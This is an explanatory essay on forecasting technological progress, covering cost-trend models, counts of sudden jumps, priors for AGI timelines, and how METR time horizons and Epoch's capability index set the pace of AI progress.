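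The forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and multiplies it by τ, the number of years ahead. If the shocks are independent, the variance of the forecast error is

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which would accumulate even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The second comes from the error in the estimated drift, which recurs in every year of the forecast. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the past data.

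For solar modules in 2013, μ was −0.10, K was 0.15 and there were 33 yearly changes. The table gives the forecasts and shows how much wider their ranges would be if the same estimates came from only five yearly changes.

| Years ahead | Median price per watt | 95% range, 33 changes | 95% range, 5 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.74 | $0.55–1.00 | $0.54–1.02 |
| 5 | $0.50 | $0.25–1.01 | $0.20–1.26 |
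| 17 | $0.15 | $0.03–0.67 | $0.01–1.90 |

The length of the record hardly matters for forecasting next year's price, but it matters much more for forecasting the price in 2030. The choice of first year also matters, because the average yearly change is the total change divided by the number of years elapsed. The estimate therefore uses only the first and last prices, and an unusual price at either end distorts it.

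### Testing thousands of past forecasts

Farmer and Lafond began with cost data on 66 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, chemicals, household appliances and milk. They dropped 13 that had not clearly become cheaper, among them nuclear power, crude oil and corn. For each of the other 53, they used every possible past date as a starting point, estimated the drift from the previous five changes and forecast costs for all the later years on record. This gave 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for no more than 20 years ahead.

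The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice what it would have been if the shocks were independent, so the typical error was about 40% larger. Farmer and Lafond could match the errors by assuming that 63% of each year's shock carries over into the next year's change. They chose 63% because it gave the best match, but the match is still informative because a single number worked for almost every horizon. Averaging direct estimates from the individual technologies gave only about 25%, which was too low to explain the errors. The 63% figure may partly make up for other flaws in the model, such as occasional changes in the drift.

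With this correction, the chance that solar modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 rises from about 1% to 5%.

Forecast errors fell as the window grew from four years to 16, roughly as they would if the growth rates were stationary. Few of the records were long enough to test longer windows. So for a typical technology in this sample, a forecaster does better by keeping old growth rates than by discarding them.

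However, Farmer and Lafond used the full records to decide which technologies were improving, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. Leaving out technologies that failed to improve makes trends look more dependable than they were. Even among the 53 technologies, in forecasts more than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted.

Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. Across the 53 technologies, K was roughly 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. This formula gives a rough estimate of K when a technology's record is too short to measure it, as with many AI benchmarks.

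### When the growth rate changes

Growth rates can change, just as event rates can. The cost of building coal plants fell for decades, then began to rise around 1980. In the early 2000s, solar prices departed far enough from their trend to noticeably widen the forecast ranges. Even Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, may be only an approximation over long periods. Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that computing has improved at an increasing rate, so a constant rate may hold only for spans of up to about 50 years.

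AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers expanded until 2020, gives four examples of much sharper breaks:

| Measure | Development | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest superconducting temperature | A new ceramic, 1987 | 0.41°C a year | 5.7°C a year |
| Airspeed record | Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year |
| Land speed record | Jet-propelled cars | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year |
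| Books produced in Western Europe | Printing press | Doubling every 104 years | Doubling every 43 years |

In each case, extrapolating the old rate would have badly underestimated later progress. But a new rate may not last either. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the record height for a structure took 7,000 years to rise from five metres to 13. Five Egyptian pyramids then raised it to 146.5 metres in about a century, and nobody built anything taller for almost 4,000 years.

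How soon a forecaster can notice a break depends on the size of the change relative to K. Suppose the pace of improvement halves and the forecaster waits until the average of the new yearly changes differs from the old drift by two standard errors. The wait is 36 years for solar modules and about four for transistors, whose cost fell much faster (μ = −0.50, K = 0.24). Both figures assume independent shocks. The waits would be nearly twice as long with the carry-over that Farmer and Lafond found.

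### Trends in time and trends in production

A growth rate can change because people start making more or less of the product. Wright's law, named after a 1936 study of aircraft, relates cost to cumulative production instead of time. Each doubling of the total number ever made cuts the cost by the same percentage, which researchers call the learning rate. Cumulative production is a covariate here, like global temperature in the heatwave models.

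Suppose the natural logarithm of cumulative production rises by 0.30 a year and that of cost falls by 0.10. Costs then fall by about 21% with each doubling of production. While production keeps growing at that pace, Wright's law and a steady trend in time give identical forecasts. If production growth slows to 0.10 a year, Wright's law predicts that the logarithm of cost will fall by only 0.033 a year. After ten years, the predicted cost is 72% of today's under Wright's law and 37% under the time trend.

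*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compared the two methods on 51 products and technologies and found them about equally accurate. Cumulative production had grown at a fairly steady exponential rate for most of these, so the data could not separate the methods well. The test also favored Wright's law by using the true future production figures, which a real forecaster would have to predict too.

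Uneven growth in production makes the learning rate easier to estimate, as long as Wright's law is correct. If production always grows by the same percentage, forecasters can't tell from the record whether costs fell because of production or with time. Lafond and colleagues therefore recommend the time trend for forecasting business as usual, and Wright's law for judging policies that would change production.

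That second use also requires production to cause the lower costs. Lower costs can instead increase production, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Lafond and colleagues also cite studies of technologies that improved rapidly with little production, or whose costs kept falling exponentially when experience did not grow exponentially. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a paper on making hydrogen from water, notes that the evidence for learning is strong for solar modules but the effect is not universal. For a new technology, the learning rate may be very uncertain or impossible to estimate.

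### Counting sudden jumps

A single invention can also put a technology far ahead of its trend. AI Impacts (2019) investigated how often this happens, as a guide to whether AI might advance abruptly. The researchers collected about 90 suggestions of abrupt progress by asking on social media, offering a bounty and searching online for graphs with sudden rises. From these they studied 38 trends in about 21 areas.

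The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600, had been rising by two a year, and reached 800 five years later. The gain of 200 would normally take 100 years but took five, so the jump is 95 years. They recorded jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least 100 years large. A researcher then judged whether each one was robust, meaning a clear departure from an established trend, because a noisy or sparse record can produce a large number even when nothing surprising happened.

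AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of at least ten years. Of these, 39 were large, and 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14 jumps, which occurred in 12 of the trends. Nuclear weapons were the most extreme of the recent events. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives per unit of weight had risen from half that of TNT to twice that of TNT. In 1945 it reached about 4,500 times that of TNT. AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more in the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018.

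Averaged across the trends, large robust jumps occurred at a rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, or 1% per decade. Pooling the years from every record instead gives about 0.02% a year, largely because some records include thousands of years with poor data. Counting by new data points rather than years gives 1.4% per point. At that rate, a field with ten new data points a year would have a 13% chance of a large robust jump each year, which is probably much too high because frequent improvements tend to be small.

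The size of a jump also depends on the measure and on the assumed shape of the trend:

- The first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, was a jump of about 2,000 years for short messages. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so for more than about 1,400 words a ship was faster.
- Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but they did not count towards the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole way without stopping, in 1919. Gradual progress in speed and range then appeared as a jump.
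- The SS *Great Eastern* of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace puts the jump at about 400 years if ship sizes had been growing exponentially. If they had been following a steeper curve, as the Royal Navy's largest ships seemed to, the jump shrinks to 11 to 13 years.

The researchers chose trends in which they suspected jumps, so AI Impacts calls its results a loose upper bound on how common jumps are. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to remove this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list compiled without regard to jumps. Sempere judged, mostly from their Wikipedia entries, that 12 had undergone a big jump. If a third of these met AI Impacts' standard for large robust jumps, that would be four technologies, or 8%, compared with 32% of AI Impacts' trends.

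Among technologies that had a big jump, the average wait was 88 years, counting from 1750 or the technology's start, whichever was later, and excluding printing. Sempere converts this into a yearly chance of about 1% for technologies that ever have such a jump and about 0.1% for technologies in general. This matches AI Impacts' yearly rate, but the match does not rule out an effect of selection on that rate, because Sempere's estimate starts mostly in 1750, while some of AI Impacts' records go back thousands of years, to when jumps were rarer.

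One commenter also pointed out that Sempere's list includes broad fields, such as robotics, that each contain many technologies. If a jump in any one of them counts, the rate for a single technology must be lower. A forecaster should therefore first decide whether the question concerns one measure or a whole field, and use the 0.1% only as a rough starting point.

### Events that have never happened

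An invention that nobody has made yet has no past frequency, but Laplace's rule, which turned 30 years without high inflation into a 3% chance of it, can still estimate its probability. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applies the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. AI research began in earnest in 1956, so by the end of 2020 it had gone 64 years without producing AGI. The rule gives a chance of 1 in 66 for the next year and about 20% for the 16 years to 2036.

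One weakness of the rule is that its answer can depend on the unit of time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine a region that has had no earthquake for a decade. If a trial is a decade, the rule gives a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade. If a trial is a year, it gives 48%, and the chance approaches 50% as the unit shrinks. They recommend using this limit. After T years without an event, the chance of none in the next t years is then 1/(1 + t/T). For AGI, this again gives a 20% chance by 2036.

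A more serious weakness is that the rule starts from a 50% chance of success on the first trial. In 1956, it would have given a 91% chance of AGI within ten years. Anyone who knew how long ambitious research usually takes would have thought that far too high. The same problem arises for disasters. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that someone applying the rule at the start of 1950, when a second country had only just acquired the bomb, would have put the chance of nuclear war that year at 50%.

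Davidson therefore replaces the 50% with a first-trial probability, f, chosen from reference classes. After n failures, the chance of at least one success in the next k trials is

k / (1/f + n + k − 1)

Setting f to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule. To choose a better value, Davidson considers four reference classes:

| Reference class | Suggested chance per year |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | 1 in 300 (conservative) to 1 in 50 (optimistic) |
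| Major technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 |

Davidson considers all four arguments weak. The first class is the most relevant, but its examples come from fields that succeeded, and the conservative figure is meant to correct for that. Davidson settles on 1 in 300, with a plausible range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

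With f = 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/(300 + 64 + 15), or 4.2%. The ends of the range for f give 1.5% and 8.9%. The 64 years of failure matter much less than the choice of f, since they reduce the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. The start date therefore matters little too. Starting the count in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, raises the chance only from 4.2% to 4.8%.

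### What counts as a trial

Counting calendar years gives a year in which a few dozen people work on AI the same weight as a year in which many thousands do. Davidson's first alternative defines a trial as a 1% increase in total researcher-years so far. To set the chance per trial, Davidson assumes the calendar-year estimate would be right for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the long-run average for American research. AI research was growing at about 11%, so each year contained about 2.5 times as many trials as a year in a typical field.

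The second alternative defines a trial as a 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system. Davidson estimates that one doubling of total research is worth roughly five doublings of computing power, based on evidence that better algorithms cut the computation needed for an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, while total research roughly doubled. The largest training run cost about $4.6 million in 2020, and Davidson considers two possible costs for 2036.

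The table gives all the trials in typical years (years of progress in a field growing at 4.3%) and uses the formula with f = 1/300.

| Trial | Typical years, 1956–2020 | Typical years, 2020–2036 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 64 | 16 | 4% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 159 | 40 | 8% |
| 1% more computing power, largest run costs $100 million | 193 | 37 | 7% |
| 1% more computing power, largest run costs $100 billion | 193 | 69 | 12% |

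(Davidson's own figure for the last row is 13%; the others match.)

Faster growth raises the forecast, but it also means that more trials have already failed. However high the growth rate of research, the chance by 2036 cannot exceed 20% unless that rate increases over time. If the rate had risen from 11% to 30% a year after 2020, the next 16 years would contain 100 typical years and the chance would be 18% instead of 8%. The last two rows of the table show the same effect for spending on computing power.

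The forecast rises much more if every researcher-year has the same chance of success, because a rapidly growing field does most of its work in later years. Combined with Laplace's rule, this assumption raises the chance of success by 2036 from 20% to 71%. Davidson prefers to define trials as percentage increases because research effort grew exponentially during the twentieth century while technology improved at a roughly steady rate, which suggests that each further step takes more work. Choosing a trial definition therefore means assuming how quickly the returns to research diminish, and a record of only failures cannot test that assumption.

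Davidson's overall estimate gives 30% weight to each of the three kinds of trial and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. The result is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, though plausible inputs give anything from 1% to 18%.

A commenter on *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* objects to the idea of trials itself, because technology improves over time and later attempts should be more likely to succeed. Davidson agrees that a constant chance is unrealistic, and also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These models gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades their estimates were within a factor of two of the simpler model’s.

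Davidson also deliberately left out how capable AI systems already are. He designed the method for someone who, since 1956, had heard only how much research and computing power went into AI each year and that AGI had not arrived. For anyone who has seen what the systems can do, the 8% is a starting point to update on that evidence.

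## Which stretch of AI history sets the current pace

Forecasters have two widely used measures of what AI systems can already do. METR, a non-profit research group, measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Epoch AI, another research group, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into one index. Both measures have risen faster since about 2024, so a forecaster who extends them has to decide how far back to start.

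### METR's time horizon

The time horizon is the human working time of the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. If p is the chance of success on a task of length t, the curve is

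ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The 50% horizon is the length at which p equals one half, which is 2^(α/β).

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish much faster. The even chance of success applies across tasks of that length, not to each one. METR first gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, who needs longer than an experienced colleague.

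### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is informative only for a short time, because at first every model fails it and a year or two later every good model passes. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which joins many benchmarks into one scale. They assume that a model with capability C, taking a benchmark of difficulty D, scores

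1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. The paper estimates all these numbers together from 1,324 scores, which cover about a fifth of the possible pairings of 179 models with 38 benchmarks. Models that took both an old benchmark and a new one connect the two.

The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. Scores on the index explain about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon. By Ho and colleagues' formula, each extra ECI point corresponds to a horizon about 17% longer.

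### Three start dates, three forecasts

In January 2026, METR published new estimates from a larger set of tasks. The best model then was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, with a horizon of 320 minutes. The table extends each of METR's trends from that point to the end of 2026.

| Trend fitted from | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 22 hours |
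| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 45 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 124 hours |

All three forecasts assume a constant growth rate and start from the same model. After 13 months, the highest is more than five times the lowest, and this ratio doubles about every 161 days.

Choosing between these growth trends is like choosing between 55 years of flood data and the last five. The trend from 2024 rests on few models, and METR gives no margin of error for it. For the trend from 2023, the 95% confidence interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which gives a time horizon of 30 to 72 hours at the end of 2026. The starting point is also uncertain. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is 170 to 729 minutes, so a forecast that used the right doubling time could still be off by a factor of two in either direction.

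Forecasters have mostly compromised between the long-run trend and the faster recent one. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated in August 2025 that the doubling time was about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast from January 2026. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of the year, and the chance of a faster recent trend raised the median to 24 hours.

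### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared trends by how well they predicted data that had not been used to fit them. The April study used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code. It fitted eight curves to each, where y is the measure and t is time:

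| Curve | Form |
|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models and another for the rest |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at a break |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which becomes infinite at t₀ |

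Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The first were OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

Epoch AI fitted every curve to the earliest few models, predicted the later ones, then added one more model to the data and repeated. It had chosen in advance to rank the curves by their typical error over the following six months. It also prepared the data in four ways, for example by counting only record-setting models or filling in the days between records, so that a busier release schedule would not look like faster progress. It then removed observations one at a time, or in blocks, to see whether the winning curve changed.

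Epoch AI found strong evidence on three of the four measures that progress had sped up rather than following a single line from 2023. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall. The reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several accelerating curves also predicted well on any one measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. These curves give similar forecasts for six months ahead but very different ones for five years ahead.

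The list of curves also benefits from hindsight, since a forecaster in early 2024 would have had no reason to include the reasoning split.

The three measures are also not independent of each other. They all lean towards programming and mathematics, and the ECI and the mathematics index share some benchmarks. Computers can check answers in both subjects, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model's successful attempts. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in abilities that are harder to check.

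The WeirdML index supports that warning, since a single line predicted it best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on such conditions. However, the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break in the trend.

Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI puts the pace at 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. By Ho and colleagues' formula, time horizons double about every 117 days at the faster pace and about every 270 days at the slower one.

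The choice of baseline matters because some AI companies use it to define safety thresholds. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), one of Anthropic's thresholds requires that progress be twice as fast as expected without AI's help and that automation be a plausible cause. If the baseline is 6 points a year, the first condition is met at 12, which the recent trend already exceeds, but if the baseline is 14, progress has to reach 28. The paper proposes measuring progress with the ECI and fitting a trend to each company's models.

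### Did the change come before reasoning models?

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI looked for a break without assuming a cause. It took the 17 models that set ECI records between December 2021 and December 2025, tried 5,000 possible break dates and kept the one that fitted best, 8 April 2024. Progress was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after.

The analysis gives a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favour of two lines over one. That would raise a 50% prior probability of a break to 85%, but a 10% prior to only 39%. The analysis does not compare the break with smooth acceleration.

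The date of the change is much less certain than the change itself. When Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the models at random, leaving some out each time, 90% of the estimated dates fell between March 2023 and August 2024, a range that ends before the release of o1-preview. For METR's time horizon, Epoch AI found a break in October 2024, just after that release.

GPT-4 has a large effect on the comparison between reasoning and non-reasoning models. In Epoch AI's September data, it scored 126.2 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus barely beat it almost a year later, with 126.5. By February 2025 the best non-reasoning model, GPT-4.5, had reached 137.6. A line through all ten record-setting non-reasoning models rises by 6.4 points a year. Without GPT-4, it rises by 10.8, which is closer to the reasoning models' 14 than to 6.4.

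Progress may have sped up in early 2024, before reasoning models existed, or GPT-4 may have scored well above the trend and made the following year look slow. GPT-4's score is too uncertain to settle which, with a 90% interval of 121 to 130. Reasoning models have improved at a much steadier pace, close to 15 points a year both from o1-mini to GPT-5 and from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, which set the record in June 2026.

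Epoch AI acknowledges that its split is not clean. Within a few months, companies began using more reinforcement learning, let models use more computing power to answer each question, and released models that reason in writing. If reinforcement learning was the main cause, it could have improved ordinary models first, and dating the change from the first reasoning models would place it too late.

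The cause also affects how long the faster pace can last. A company's spending on reinforcement learning can grow faster than its total computing budget only until it takes up most of that budget. If the 89-day doubling time held until July 2026 and then returned to 196 days, the horizon at the end of the year would be about 56 hours instead of 124. AI would still be well ahead of the old trend, but the faster years would no longer be the right guide to its growth.

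### How soon a new pace would show

Ho and colleagues estimate that their method could detect a doubling in the pace of progress after about two to three months. The scatter in Epoch AI's data makes this plausible. Record-setting reasoning models typically score about 1.2 points above or below their trend line. If the pace doubled from 14 points a year to 28, the best score would be 2.3 points above the old line after two months and 3.5 after three, which is two to three times the usual scatter.

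This assumes that a new record arrives in time and that its score is accurate. Thirteen reasoning models set records in the 21 months to June 2026, or only one or two every two or three months. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval, which includes errors in the scores, extends about five points above the trend and widens over time. If the pace had doubled in June 2026, typical new records would have fallen outside this interval only after about five months. A change from 6 to 12 points a year would take longer to detect, because the two trends separate more slowly.

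A slowdown can be harder to see, since only record-setting models count. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, and no model scored higher in the September data, which included releases up to mid-August. The trend had by then reached 164.5. That two-point gap was well within the prediction interval, so it was no reason to abandon the trend. Extending the line gives 170 at the end of 2026, with an interval of 166 to 176. Progress at only 6 points a year from June would give 166, at the bottom of that interval.

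### When the yardstick changes

New tasks can change a trend even if the models stay the same. METR's January update increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024 from 109 to 89. Older models did worse on the new set and newer ones better: the estimate for a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The old estimates would have given forecasts of 26 and 62 hours for the end of 2026 instead of 45 and 124. (METR also re-estimated fewer models, which may explain part of the difference.)

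METR considers the new set better but has no strict rule for which tasks to include, so the trend describes a particular collection of tasks. This is similar to the disputes over which wars to count, except that METR has to keep adding tasks as models become too capable for the old ones.

Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of these and estimated the rest. Cotra, who works at METR, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. All three forecasts for the end of 2026 are above 16 hours, so we cannot tell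 which was right using the tasks that produced them.

The lower part of the scale has a different problem. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, but estimated this relation from the data, which improved predictions of held-out results. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes of human time. A tenfold increase in the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

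The best models crossed that easy stretch between early 2023 and late 2024, which probably makes the trends from 2023 and 2024 too steep. One rough correction is to use only models beyond it. The horizon doubled about every 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes, February 2025) and Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes, nine months later). At that rate, it would reach about 63 hours at the end of 2026. This is much faster growth than the 196-day trend, so the easy stretch alone does not explain the acceleration. But this estimate uses only two models, both with wide margins of error.

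*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises the more basic objection that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size. One more degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but nobody knows whether the step from 126 to 130 on the ECI is as large as the step from 156 to 160. Without equal units, the data can show which model is better but not whether progress is accelerating. For example, if we doubled the length of the scale below 130, every model would keep its rank, but much of the early slowness would disappear.

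This is a good reason not to read "twice as fast" as a fact about intelligence. It matters less to someone forecasting the measure itself, because a prediction that a model will complete half of a given set of 40-hour tasks can be right or wrong whatever the units mean. The agreement between the ECI and the time horizon is also weaker evidence than it seems, since both depend heavily on tasks that a computer can score.

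### Benchmarks and real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares benchmark forecasts with data from inside AI companies. He uses each model's 80% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. The horizons he derives from ECI scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. He estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes. The original AI 2027 scenario, a forecast of rapid AI progress by Kokotajlo and colleagues, overshoots by a factor of more than 100.

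The gap depends on the success rate used. OpenAI published the data in November in *Research acceleration* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. A logistic curve through that figure and the 12-minute figure gives a 50% horizon of about two hours. Naam's conversion must give a 50% horizon of more than 26.7 hours, since models can do longer tasks when the required success rate is lower. The gap at 50% is therefore still at least twelvefold.

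Naam responds to three objections, each of which has some force:

- **The ECI may be the wrong measure to convert.** Ho and colleagues fitted their formula when the longest horizons were a few hours, and METR's own measurements become unreliable above 16. A figure of 26.7 hours at 80% success is a long extrapolation.
- **Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies.** Outsiders can't easily check this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.
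- **Some real tasks may be impossible.** If 15% of the tasks in a company's records cannot be done as described, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If 20% are impossible, it has to complete all of them.

METR had also warned that its tasks are cleaner than real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. So a large gap is not surprising.

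AI's time horizon can be shorter on real work than on benchmarks and still grow at the same rate. If the horizon on real work were always one thirty-third of the benchmark horizon, both would double equally fast, and real work would lag by about five doublings, or 15 months at the 89-day pace and 22 months at the 131-day pace. Someone forecasting when AI will take over research would then have to add this delay but could keep the growth rate.

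Naam's more important claim is therefore that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October. But four months is a short record, and the tasks may have changed in that time. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), notes that researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work. If they save their hardest two-hour problems for better agents, the success rate on two-hour tasks will understate the improvement. Testing each new model on the same set of real tasks would provide better evidence than either kind of trend does now.

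Some tests of this kind have begun. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the models, including the two that top the ECI, met the standard expected of an employee. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

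Another approach is to measure how much time a better model saves. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training AI, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The two models came out four months apart, and their ECI scores imply that the time horizon roughly tripled between them. A pilot on a single task cannot establish a general ratio, but it illustrates why a forecaster should not treat a doubled time horizon as doubled research speed.

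## When one AI model lands far above the trend

A single model can make people doubt a growth trend. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. Some people saw the model as a sign that AI progress had sped up again, as it had in 2024. Others thought the model was roughly on schedule, and both sides had supporting measurements.

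### How far ahead was it?

A model is seven months ahead of a trend if the trend line reaches the model's score seven months later. Estimates of Mythos Preview's lead range from under one month to ten months.

| Measure | Months ahead of trend |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's cyber index | 7 (90% interval 3 to 13) |
| Early cyber tests, pooled | 0.75 |
| Anthropic's own version of the ECI | 5 to 7 |
| Public ECI, estimated from published scores | 1 to 2 |
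| SWE-bench Pro (programming) | 3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 10 |

The top figure comes from Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. The others come from *How good is Mythos?*, a blog post written a month after the announcement.

The two cyber estimates differ partly because the model had two versions. Many early results came from a checkpoint (a copy saved during development) that was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic's partners received was much better. Some of the early tests were also nearly saturated, so even a far stronger model could hardly score higher on them. Epoch AI's index includes newer and harder tests.

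That index mostly measures how well a model exploits known flaws. The evidence that Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws is weaker. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage to people looking for them. More searching finds more flaws even if nothing else has changed, just as a growing network of stations detects more earthquakes. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a code library that other AI tools had already checked.

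The two versions of the ECI disagree largely because they compare the model with different predecessors. Anthropic's version includes only Anthropic models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from the company's chart that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February and Mythos Preview about 161 two months later, a gain that had previously taken about six months. On the public index, the estimated score rose from 155.0 to 160.4, which would take four to five months at the usual 14 points a year. Subtracting the two months that had passed, and the nearly two months by which Opus 4.6 trailed the trend of record-setting models, leaves Mythos Preview about one month ahead of that trend.

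Even that one-month gap may come from the choice of date. *How good is Mythos?* dates other models by their general release and Mythos Preview by its announcement. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June, its score was within a point of the trend.

Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified is the most striking figure in the table and the least reliable. OpenAI had found that at least 16.4% of the benchmark's problems were faulty, many of them rejecting correct answers. To score 93.9%, Mythos Preview must have passed more than half of the faulty problems, which suggests that it had memorised some answers.

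### Doubling times that kept shrinking

In November 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that models' 80% time horizons on cyber tasks were doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, which implies 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concludes that it is unclear whether the two models are an isolated break or part of a faster trend.

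A model's lead in months depends on which trend the forecaster uses. A model that handles tasks twice as long as predicted is eight months ahead on the slower trend and 4.7 months ahead on the faster one.

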